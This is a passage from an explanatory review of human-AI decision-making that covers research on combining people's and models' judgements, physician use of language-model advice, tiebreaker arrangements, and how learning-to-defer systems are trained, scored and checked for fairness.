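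A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the model than either would alone. If the person and the model were equally precise, the error would be 0.455 instead of 0.481. Two independent sources of this quality would have brought it down to 0.333, so the overlap itself raises the error far more than the double counting does here. Amin and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training models to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from old.

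They also conclude that if models keep improving and people get no better at using them, the model alone will eventually outperform the person and model together. That follows in their framework, but it assumes a person who makes only one kind of mistake and weighs everything else perfectly. The radiologists in the knee study had a different problem. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they rejected its answer in five out of six cases.

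### No safe rule

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning a person's and a model's probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some settings, be less accurate than both of them, unless it in effect always follows the same one. This is true even if both are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which either gives an 80% chance, 80% turn out positive. A hospital whose staff are bad at deciding when to trust a model might adopt a rule such as following whichever of the two is more confident, but that rule could do worse than either alone.

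Two invented hospitals show why. In each, a doctor and a model both give 100 patients a probability of being ill.

| Doctor | Model | Patients | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The doctor and the model are calibrated at both hospitals. For example, the doctor gives 50 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 40 of them are. If each diagnoses everyone above 50%, each is correct for 70 patients. For the 20 patients they disagree about, one estimate is 80% and the other is 40%. Following the more confident estimate means diagnosing all 20, because 80% is further from 50%. That rule is correct for 80 patients at hospital B but only 60 at hospital A, where it does worse than either the doctor or the model. Diagnosing only the patients whom both consider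 likely to be ill is correct for 80 patients at hospital A and 60 at hospital B.

The probabilities are the same at both hospitals, so nobody could choose the right rule by looking at them. Each hospital needs records of what happened to past patients when the doctor and the model disagreed, because knowing their overall accuracy and calibration is not enough.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a rule fitted to past disagreements can still work well. The theorem also has one exception: if either the person or the model is calibrated and completely certain, following that one is always safe. Being 95% certain is not enough, because the forecast may be wrong in exactly the cases where the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving either the person or the model the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes, which would cover cases like Meehl's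 broken leg.

A person can also misread a good prediction because they are mistaken about the data the model learned from. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. The best decision depends on how the patients in the training data were treated. If they received little treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life, but if they received the heaviest treatment, palliative care would be kinder.

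Nyberg and colleagues then simulated a perfectly rational doctor who sees one prediction from a model fitted to 1,000 past patients and chooses between two doses of a drug. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the drug worked, the prediction corrected the mistake and patients did better. But some mistaken beliefs about only the doses that past patients had received left patients worse off than if the doctor had never seen a prediction. A simulation of a simple linear model can show that this harm is possible, but not how common it is. Still, developers could easily guard against it by telling doctors how the patients in the training data had been treated.

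### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of human-AI combinations. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the human or the AI alone.

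The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One study shows both results with the same experimental design and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

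Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This may be true, but a simpler explanation is that people mostly keep their own answers. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a model accepted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Keeping their own answers is usually a good policy only for people who are more accurate than the model.

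The review's results varied enormously from one experiment to another, and the reviewers could only partly explain why. The review also compared the combination with the better of two measured scores, which is slightly unfair to the combination because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. This bias is probably small compared with a gap of half a standard deviation.

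The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell 0.27 short of the better baseline. Courts and hospitals mostly face tasks of this kind. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination was 0.19 ahead, but with only 34 such results the gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging because designers often rely on these to help people spot errors.

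The experiments also used models from 2023 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since then, so AI now outperforms people on more tasks, and on those tasks a person and an AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone.

Newer clinical data fit this pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed two studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without a model. Together the studies covered six settings and 8,723 reads, each a single clinician's judgement of a single case. In all six settings, clinicians did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone.

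The score rewards good probabilities as well as correct diagnoses. Someone who gives probability *p* to a condition scores 1 − (p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has the condition and 0.36 if not. For melanoma, the model's advice raised clinicians' average score by 0.084 but left them 0.021 below the model. With explanations added, the gain was smaller (0.071) and the shortfall larger (0.033). For chest X-rays, the gains ranged from 0.002 to 0.019 and the shortfalls from 0.014 to 0.025.

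The six out of six result is weaker evidence than it seems because the settings come from only two studies. Two of the four X-ray gains were also too small to rule out chance. The score penalises overconfidence, so clinicians who made the same diagnoses as the model but overstated their certainty would score below it. Part of the shortfall might therefore disappear if clinicians gave better probabilities, even if their diagnoses stayed the same.

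Khosravi and Huo contrast these studies with a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. An AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people working with the agent passed 31.11%. Because the agent so rarely succeeded alone, people had almost no correct solutions to spoil, and they could use whatever parts of its work were good. People and the agent complemented each other here, but the result provides little evidence about tasks that an agent can already finish by itself.

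### Doctors with language models

Language models might change this, because they can give reasons and cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse.

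The counts in the study imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its wrong answers but changed 67 of its right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy with CORA's help was 4.9 points lower than CORA's alone. In the terms of the previous section, the gain of 11.8 points is CORA's 16.7-point advantage over the unassisted physicians, minus the 4.9 points lost by having physicians decide. The shortfall is unlikely to be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the assisted physicians, 80.0% to 85.2%, lies below 87.5%.

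These physicians were much more willing to change their minds than the clinicians in the knee study. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. Both figures depended heavily on whether they thought that CORA's sources supported what it said:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
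|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

So citations seem to have made physicians easier to persuade, but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Checking the sources was still useful, because CORA was less reliable when no source supported its answer. By the majority view of the physicians who rated each question, it was right 66% of the time in those cases, compared with 93% when a source supported the answer.

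Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random, so questions with convincing sources may have differed in other ways. All the physicians also answered alone first, so some of their improvement could have come from considering the questions twice. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a physician learns from examining a patient. With a real patient, a physician might correct more of the model's wrong answers by knowing things that the model did not.

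Randomised trials avoid the problem of answering twice, but they need to be large to detect a loss of this size. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned paediatricians, internists and neurologists to groups, with a calculation that 35 physicians per group would be enough to detect a 16-point difference. By the same calculation, detecting a five-point difference would take about 360 per group. A trial with 35 per group can detect a large benefit from giving physicians a language model, but it would probably miss a five-point gap between the assisted physicians and the model alone.

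### Judging separately

Since people handle advice badly, one alternative is to withhold the model's answer from them. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the model's answer, breaks the tie. At least one person has therefore independently reached every final decision, which may matter where the law requires human involvement.

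The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate than ordinary advice on all ten existing datasets used to compare them, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The datasets contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

The gain came from how each arrangement settles disagreements. The first person and the model disagreed in about a third of all cases (21% in which the model was right and 13% in which it was wrong).

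| | Advice | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: final decision follows it | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong: final decision rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice rescued 80% of the 13%, or about 10 points, and spoiled 66% of the 21%, or about 14 points, which puts them an estimated 3.5 points below the model alone. With a tiebreaker, rescued and spoiled answers each come to about 6 points, so this arrangement roughly matched the model alone on average, with better results on some datasets and worse on others. It avoided the net loss that occurred when people received advice, but did not produce complementarity in general.

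In theory, using a tiebreaker should work better. If everyone's errors are independent, it corrects the model when the model is wrong and both people are right, and adds an error when the model is right and both people are wrong. The result is more accurate than the model alone if the square of each person's odds of being right is greater than the model's odds. People who are right 75% of the time have odds of three to one, so two of them could improve on any model that is less than 90% accurate. But people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the model. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the model, the tiebreakers were right only 47% of the time.

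The tiebreaker's skill matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. For someone in the middle third, a tiebreaker from the top third was 9.7 points better than receiving advice, and one from the bottom third was 3.3 points worse. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors read every case and save its best diagnosticians for disagreements. The arrangement is a poor choice where people have little skill. In a hotel-review task where people were right only 51% of the time, it did worse than some versions of advice with explanations.

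The comparison also favours the tiebreaker because that arrangement used more labour. Depending on the dataset, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, whereas the advice arrangement had only one person throughout. A fairer test would give the advice arrangement the same amount of extra labour, perhaps by having a second person review the cases where the first rejected the model's answer.

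No one in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues paired judgments that people had already made alone, and someone who knows that a colleague and a model disagree may judge differently. Tiebreakers in a clinic may also see the model's answer, as the arbitration panels did in the British breast-screening study.

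## How deferral systems are trained and scored

Deferral needs a person to judge only some cases, while advice and the tiebreaker arrangement need one for every case. The person can also decide the deferred cases without seeing the model's answer. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason to prefer deferral, since people often accept a model's wrong advice. But the system has to choose which cases go to the person, and choosing badly can make the system less accurate than the model alone.

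### The loss and the ideal rule

Developers train two components, a classifier and a rejector. The classifier takes the features of a case, *x*, and outputs *h(x)*, a prediction of the true outcome, *y*. The rejector takes the same features and outputs *r(x)*, which is 0 if the classifier's prediction stands and 1 if the case goes to a person. The person gives an answer, *m*, perhaps using information that the classifier lacks, such as an interview.

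A loss function scores the classifier and rejector together. For each case, the loss is

- 1 if the classifier decides and h(x) ≠ y, and 0 if it decides correctly
- 1 + c if the person decides and m ≠ y, and c if the person decides correctly

The penalty for using the person's time, *c*, is measured in errors. If *c* is 0.1, ten human reviews add as much to the loss as one wrong decision. Training adjusts the classifier and rejector to minimize the average loss.

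The ideal rule follows from comparing the two options for cases with the same features. Let *p(x)* be the chance that the model's best guess is right, and *q(x)* the chance that the person is right. If the model decides, the average loss is 1 − p(x). If the person decides, it is 1 − q(x) + c. Deferring is therefore better when

q(x) − c > p(x)

So the system should defer when the person's chance of being right, less the cost of asking, is greater than the model's.

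An older and simpler method defers whenever the model is unsure. It goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s, and it uses only *p(x)*. The method is ideal if the person is equally accurate on every case, but cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows that deferring the least confident answers can be worse than deferring at random, although there the small model deferred to a larger model instead of a person. The small model alone was right 92.7% of the time, and the larger one 87.5%. Deferring the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy to 93.4%, but deferring the least confident half lowered it to 87.7%. Deferring a random half would have given about 90.1%. The two models did about equally well on the half where the small model was more confident,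 but the larger model was ten points worse on the half it received.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a court or clinic has 1,000 cases. Group A has 650 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and group B has 150 of each. The model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones in both groups. Group B has a larger share of hard cases, so the model's overall accuracy is 92.5% for A and 77.5% for B.

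The table shows what happens when the system defers all the hard cases to a person. A reliable reviewer gets 85% of them right, while an uneven one gets 85% of A's hard cases right but only 55% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.5% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reliable reviewer, all hard cases | 94.3% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 4.3 points |
| Uneven reviewer, all hard cases | 94.3% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 19.3 points |
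| Uneven reviewer, only A's hard cases | 94.3% | 77.5% | 89.3% | 16.8 points |

The reliable reviewer helps both groups, but helps B much more because half of B's cases are hard. With the uneven reviewer, group B is worse off than with the model alone, but overall accuracy still rises by half a point, so a court that checked only that figure would think deferral was working.

A system that defers whenever the model is unsure defers the same cases to both reviewers, because the model's confidence doesn't depend on who the reviewer is. The ideal rule also accounts for the reviewer's accuracy. If there is no penalty for using the reviewer's time (*c* = 0), it defers all the hard cases to the reliable reviewer but only A's hard cases to the uneven one, as in the last row. This assumes that neither reviewer is better than the model on easy cases. If *c* is above 0.25, the ideal rule defers nothing,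 because even the reliable reviewer is only 25 points better than the model.

The ideal rule in the last row is ideal only for accuracy. It leaves no one in group B worse off, but it widens the gap between the groups because only group A benefits. A court might also object to a rule under which a defendant's group determines whether a judge or a machine hears the case.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" and included the person's mistakes in the loss. In their example, a model often misses melanomas without pigment, but it should still decide these cases if the doctor misses them even more often. They also proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, their method reduces to the older one, which applies a fixed penalty for each case the model declines.

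The simpler of the two versions takes the score from a trained classifier and defers every case whose score falls between two thresholds. It can set the thresholds to suit the person, but it treats two cases with the same score alike, even if the person is good at one and bad at the other. The fuller version trains two neural networks together, one to predict the outcome and one to decide from the features of the case whether to defer.

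To this they added a fairness penalty:

½ (difference in false positive rates + difference in false negative rates)

The penalty applies to differences in rates between two groups, and a weight sets how much it matters relative to accuracy. The rates come from the final decisions, including the person's, so training can make the model compensate for a biased person, for instance by deferring less often on the group that the person treats badly.

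A penalty like this can also make one group worse off without helping the other. In the court example, deferring group A's hard cases to the uneven reviewer cuts the overall error rate by 1.25 points but widens the accuracy gap between groups A and B by about 1.8 points. If the court penalises that gap with a weight above 0.7, training will select the model alone, which raises group A's error rate and leaves group B's unchanged.

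Madras and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. They used the COMPAS data from Florida to predict reoffending, with Black and non-Black defendants as the groups. They used Heritage Health, a set of insurance records, to predict whether a patient had other serious illnesses, with patients over and under 70 as the groups.

They had no suitable records of human decisions, so they used simulated experts, which are programs that stand in for people. Each was a neural network that received a fact the model did not have. There were three kinds:

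- An accurate expert, with an error rate of 24% on COMPAS (the model's was 29%) and 16% on Heritage Health (the model's was 21%).
- A biased expert, which they trained with the fairness penalty reversed so that it would treat the groups unequally.
- An inconsistent expert, made by flipping 30% of the answers about younger defendants or male patients. It was less accurate overall than the model.

The baselines were unusually thorough. They included an ordinary model alone, the simulated expert alone, a system that declined cases at a fixed penalty and, for the accurate expert, a fairness-constrained model. With the accurate expert, learning to defer was more accurate for a given gap than the fixed-penalty system, which itself beat both kinds of model alone. With the inconsistent expert, the best deferral systems were more accurate than either the expert or the model because they sent the expert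 more cases from the group it judged reliably. These systems also did better for the worst-served of four subgroups, one of which was young Black defendants.

The extra fact in the COMPAS experiment, however, was whether the defendant later committed a violent offence, which is part of the outcome and which no judge could know. So the experiment shows that the method can make good use of a well-informed person, but it gives little idea of how much real judges would add. Research on deferral has since concentrated on accuracy, and according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks do not evaluate fairness and deferral together.

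### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A count of mistakes gives them no direction, because a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions and so leaves the count the same. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. In ordinary classification, the usual surrogate is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true answer.

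A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it always leads to the right decisions, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to tasks with more than two possible answers, and proved that the extended loss was not consistent. When they used it to train a system on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training photographs fell towards zero while the simulated expert's loss stayed the same, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

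Their solution treats "defer" as one more class. For a task with ten classes, the network divides a total probability of 1 among eleven options. The loss for each training case is

−log(probability of the true class) − [m = y] log(probability of "defer")

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The network therefore gets credit for deferring only on cases where the person was right.

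To see why this works, take cases where class *k* is correct with probability η_k and the person is right with probability *q*. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each class η_k/(1 + q) and "defer" q/(1 + q). The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the highest value exactly when *q* is greater than the largest η_k, which is the ideal rule with *c* set to zero.

For a hard case in the two-group example, the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time, that guess gets a score of 0.60/1.85 = 0.32 and "defer" gets 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right only 55% of the time, the scores are 0.39 and 0.35, so the model decides.

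Mozannar and Sontag compared their joint training loss with a method that trains a classifier, separately trains a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and then uses whichever of the classifier and the person is more likely to be right. On CIFAR-10, their loss beat that method by about one point on average, and by nearly eight points with only 2,000 training images. Joint training can help when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. If a person is always right about the larger of two groups, joint training can fit the classifier to the smaller group alone, whereas separate training fits it to both and may produce a classifier that does badly on each.

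The comparison with the model alone is less impressive. In a test with labels from real annotators, who were right about 95% of the time, the joint system reached 96.3% accuracy, while the classifier alone scored 90.5%. Mozannar and Sontag had deliberately weakened the classifier to compare training methods, which is reasonable for that purpose. But they note that the same type of network can reach 96.2% with standard improvements, so a better model could have nearly matched the joint system without any people.

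They also found that deferral can widen a gap between groups even when the person is fair. The task was to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and the simulated moderator was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier's false positive rates for the two kinds of tweet differed by 22.6 points, and the moderator's by only 3. When the system deferred to whichever of the classifier and moderator was more likely to be right, the gap was 44.9 points. Their own method did not do significantly better.

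This could happen if the moderator corrects mostly one group's false alarms. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 50% of harmless tweets in African-American English and 27% of other harmless tweets. If it is confident when it makes the first kind of mistake but unsure when it makes the second, most of the second kind will go to the moderator. The rates might then fall to 47% and 2%, nearly doubling the gap even though both groups get fewer false alarms.

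### What later work changed

Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and very flexible models, so it is less informative about small ones. Mozannar and colleagues built a case in which a linear classifier and a linear rejector could together make no mistakes, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. They proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably do much better than guessing at this problem, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. They also gave a new surrogate for larger problems and an exact method for moderately sized ones. The exact method lets developers cap the number of deferrals or require equal error rates across groups. Anqi Mao and colleagues later settled an open question by proving that the surrogate is also consistent in the earlier sense, according to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*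 (2026).

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 is on choosing among several experts. In theory, the system should still choose the model or person most likely to be right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also allows experts to charge different fees. In practice, the 2020 surrogate works poorly with many experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, explain that it rewards the network once for every expert who was right, so adding experts who know the same things distorts the training.

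In a test on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped, the classifier alone was right about 91% of the time. With the 2020 surrogate, the joint system scored 81.5% with eight experts and 71.2% with 32. The four other published methods tested also scored below the classifier alone. Only the paper's own method beat it, by about one percentage point.

Their method compares the estimated probability of each class with the estimated probability that each expert is right. It resembles the obvious method that Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve on, except that one network can learn both sets of estimates. With real annotators' labels, every method scored between 94.6% and 96.2%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. But annotators are right about 95% of the time on these photographs, so most of the gain comes from giving photographs to people who are more accurate than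 the classifier.

### Accuracy-coverage curves

The amount of deferral that a given penalty for deferring will produce is hard to predict. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the model deferred every case when the penalty was below 0.05, and at high penalties the system performed like a model that could not defer. Researchers therefore usually report accuracy at many levels of coverage.

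To plot a system's performance against coverage, researchers rank the test cases by how strongly the trained system's rejector favours deferral, then give the person the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. At 100% coverage the model decides every case, and at 0% the person does. Deferring cases at random gives a straight line between these endpoints, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses as a baseline.

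Many papers then reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. This average can hide the most important comparison. Suppose the uneven reviewer from the example is right on 85% of easy cases. The system first defers the cases that the model is least sure about.

| Coverage | Cases the person decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 88.0% |
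| 80% | All hard cases | 88.5% |
| 40% | All hard cases and half the easy ones | 84.5% |
| 0% | All | 80.5% |

The average over the whole curve is about 85.3%, compared with 84.3% for deferring at random, so a paper could fairly report an improvement of one point. However, the model alone gets 88%, and the joint system beats it only when coverage is between 75% and 100%, by at most half a point. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) reports this kind of improvement, measured as area over random deferral, which does not show whether the system beats the model alone.

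The average can also mislead in the other direction. If a person is right 95% of the time and a model 85%, random deferral averages 90%, which beats the model by five points without any skill in choosing cases.

Reporting the highest point on the curve of accuracy against coverage can overstate the benefit of deferral. The model alone is one end of the curve, so the highest point can never be below it, and with many points, one will probably be higher by luck. Mozannar and Sontag reported the highest point for chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who was more accurate on patients with support devices such as tubes. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the coverage on one set of cases and measuring accuracy on another.

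The classifier at the end of the curve may also be a poor substitute for the model alone, because training it for deferral can make it less accurate. In the experiment by Montreuil and colleagues with 32 simulated experts, one method's classifier was 68% accurate by itself, compared with 91% for an ordinary classifier. A joint system could be more accurate than the first classifier but much less accurate than the second, so the baseline should be a model trained to decide every case.

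In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object to drawing the curves by ranking the test cases, because ranking requires having all the cases at once and patients arrive one at a time. They also show that the same method produces different curves depending on the coverage target used in training, so researchers could pick the most flattering one. They instead add a penalty that grows if coverage falls below a target, and train a separate system for each target. This is more work, but each point on the curve then describes a system that a hospital could run.

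Some papers compare the joint system with both the model alone and the best expert alone. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) finds a range of settings in which the joint system beats both.

### Practical limits

The standard training methods need both a human answer and a true outcome for every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses online fraud to show how either can be missing. Analysts might review only the 5% of purchases that the model was unsure about. Developers could use those reviews to guess what the analysts would have said about the rest, but the guesses may be wrong because the unreviewed purchases differ from the reviewed ones. The true outcome may also be missing, because nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent.

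Some methods for deferring to a team of analysts need every analyst's answer on every training case. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) needs only one analyst's answer per case. It trains a single model to predict, from the case and the analyst's identity, whether that analyst will be right, so the model can learn from the whole team's records.

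If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the ideal rule sends that analyst every case the model does not keep, which may be more than one person can handle. Alves and colleagues instead assign cases in batches to minimize the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. Managers can change the limits from day to day without retraining anything. In tests with nine simulated analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

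A workload limit can also affect fairness. Suppose the reliable reviewer in the two-group example has time for only 50 of the 200 hard cases. Each review adds the same expected gain, so overall accuracy is 89.3% whichever 50 the system picks. The gap between the groups is 16.8 points if all 50 cases come from group A, but 10.8 points if they all come from group B. Because both choices give the same overall accuracy, a system that considers only accuracy might select cases by file order.

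Staff absences cause a different problem, because a classifier that has learned to ignore the cases meant for people will do badly on them if nobody is available. Leitão et al. and Alves et al. therefore prefer to train the classifier separately on all the cases. This gives up some of the benefit that Mozannar and Sontag found in training the parts together, but a hospital or bank would probably accept that to have a model that still works when people are off sick.

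Experts' accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A drop of that size can change whether a case should be deferred. With a review cost of 0.2, deferring a hard case to someone who is right 85% of the time is better than using the model, since 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 is more than the model's 0.60. If that person's accuracy falls to 74%, using the model is better, since 0.74 − 0.20 = 0.54.

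Mou and colleagues train a rejector that considers whether the person has recently been right, and it beat ordinary deferral in tests with simulated experts. But it can learn whether the person was right only from deferred cases whose outcomes are known. In bail decisions, the outcome may take months, so the system could not detect a judge tiring over a morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) avoids this delay by using the number of cases a person has already handled, which is always available, though people tire at different rates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for queues by making the penalty for deferring a case depend on how busy the experts are.

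Finally, handing a whole case to a person discards the model's information about it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model is given one fact and the person another, and neither fact alone predicts the outcome better than a coin toss. The system is right half the time no matter how it divides the cases between them, but a predictor that used both facts would do better.

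Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, therefore ask people about parts of a case. In a test on scientific peer review, a language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and their method chose three that would also get a human rating. Predictions of the paper's overall score were almost as accurate with these three human ratings as with all ten. However, a language model had extracted the human ratings from finished reviews. Reviewers who had written about the whole paper may have rated the three aspects better than reviewers asked only about those three would.

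## Simulated experts and simulated participants

Researchers used simulated experts to develop most of the deferral methods described so far. A deferral system can send any case to any person, so a full test requires knowing what every person would have said about every case. With 20 radiologists and 5,000 scans, that means 100,000 readings. Comparing advice with deferral takes even more readings, because a radiologist who has seen the model's answer to a scan can no longer judge that scan independently.

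One reason to simulate experts is that real data are scarce. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, found only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for training a system that chooses among several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays. In the other, 170 crowd workers labelled 1,471 tweets, but each worker saw only about 87, too few to show what any one of them is good at. Alves, Leitão and colleagues, in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, attribute the simplistic simulated experts in many benchmarks to the cost of experts' time. Ethics is another reason to simulate, because it would be wrong to give a judge false risk scores about real defendants to see whether the judge notices.

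The simplest simulated expert is made by replacing a random share of the true labels, say 5%, with wrong ones. A slightly more complex expert is good at some kinds of case and bad at others. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, used photographs in 100 classes and simulated one expert who always recognised 90 of the classes and another who always recognised 60. In the remaining classes, each expert guessed, usually picking a similar class.

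Madras and colleagues instead trained a second model with an extra piece of information and used it as the expert. Alves and colleagues avoid this method because the two models learn from much the same data in the same way, so they may agree more than a person and a model would. Researchers can also fit a model to a real person's decisions, or prompt a language model to act as a study participant.

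### FairHAI and PecMan

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* introduced FairHAI, a benchmark that tests fairness and deferral together, and a new method called PecMan in April 2026. The benchmark uses four public medical image collections, one of skin lesions, one of mammograms and two of chest X-rays. Every task is a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the patients fall into two groups by sex, age or race.

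PecMan's training has three steps. The first trains an image model with a loss that gives extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose errors stand out. The second adds a separate classifier for each group, such as men and women. The third trains a gate and a merging component. For each image, the gate chooses the classifiers, the person or a mixture of them, and the merging component combines their answers. The gate never receives the patient's group, but in a test on skin lesions where half the cases went to the classifiers, it chose the classifier for the patient's own sex about 70% of the time.

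The researchers simulated the expert by flipping true labels at random, and no doctors took part. They set the expert's error rate about three percentage points below the image model's. The expert was therefore 98% accurate on skin lesions and 95% on both sets of chest X-rays. On mammograms, it was 92% accurate for women aged 55 or under and 98% for older women. The three-point difference came from a review of AI for detecting fractures, which is not one of the benchmark's tasks.

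FairHAI's main score is the AUC averaged over all levels of coverage. The AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The table gives the average AUC for three of the collections. FairDi is the best of the fairness-constrained models on these three.

| | Skin lesions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model alone (calculated) | 84.7 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
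| Ordinary model, averaged with expert | 91.3 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| FairDi, averaged with expert | 95.9 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Deferral with a fairness penalty | 94.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| PecMan | 97.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Simulated expert alone (calculated) | 98.0 | 93.6 | 95.0 |

The ordinary model and FairDi cannot defer, so the researchers paired each model's score with the expert's. The ordinary model's score can be calculated from the average of the two and the expert's score. The expert's score follows from the simulation rule, because AUC equals accuracy for someone who answers only yes or no and makes errors equally often on sick and healthy patients.

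On skin lesions, PecMan is 13 points ahead of the ordinary model alone. About half of that comes from the simulation rule, since averaging in an expert who is 98% accurate adds 6.7 points without any skill in choosing cases. Replacing the ordinary model with FairDi, which involves no person, adds another 4.6 points, and PecMan's own design adds the remaining 1.7. On the chest X-rays in the table, the simulation rule adds 4.5 points, FairDi 0.9 and PecMan's design 1.6.

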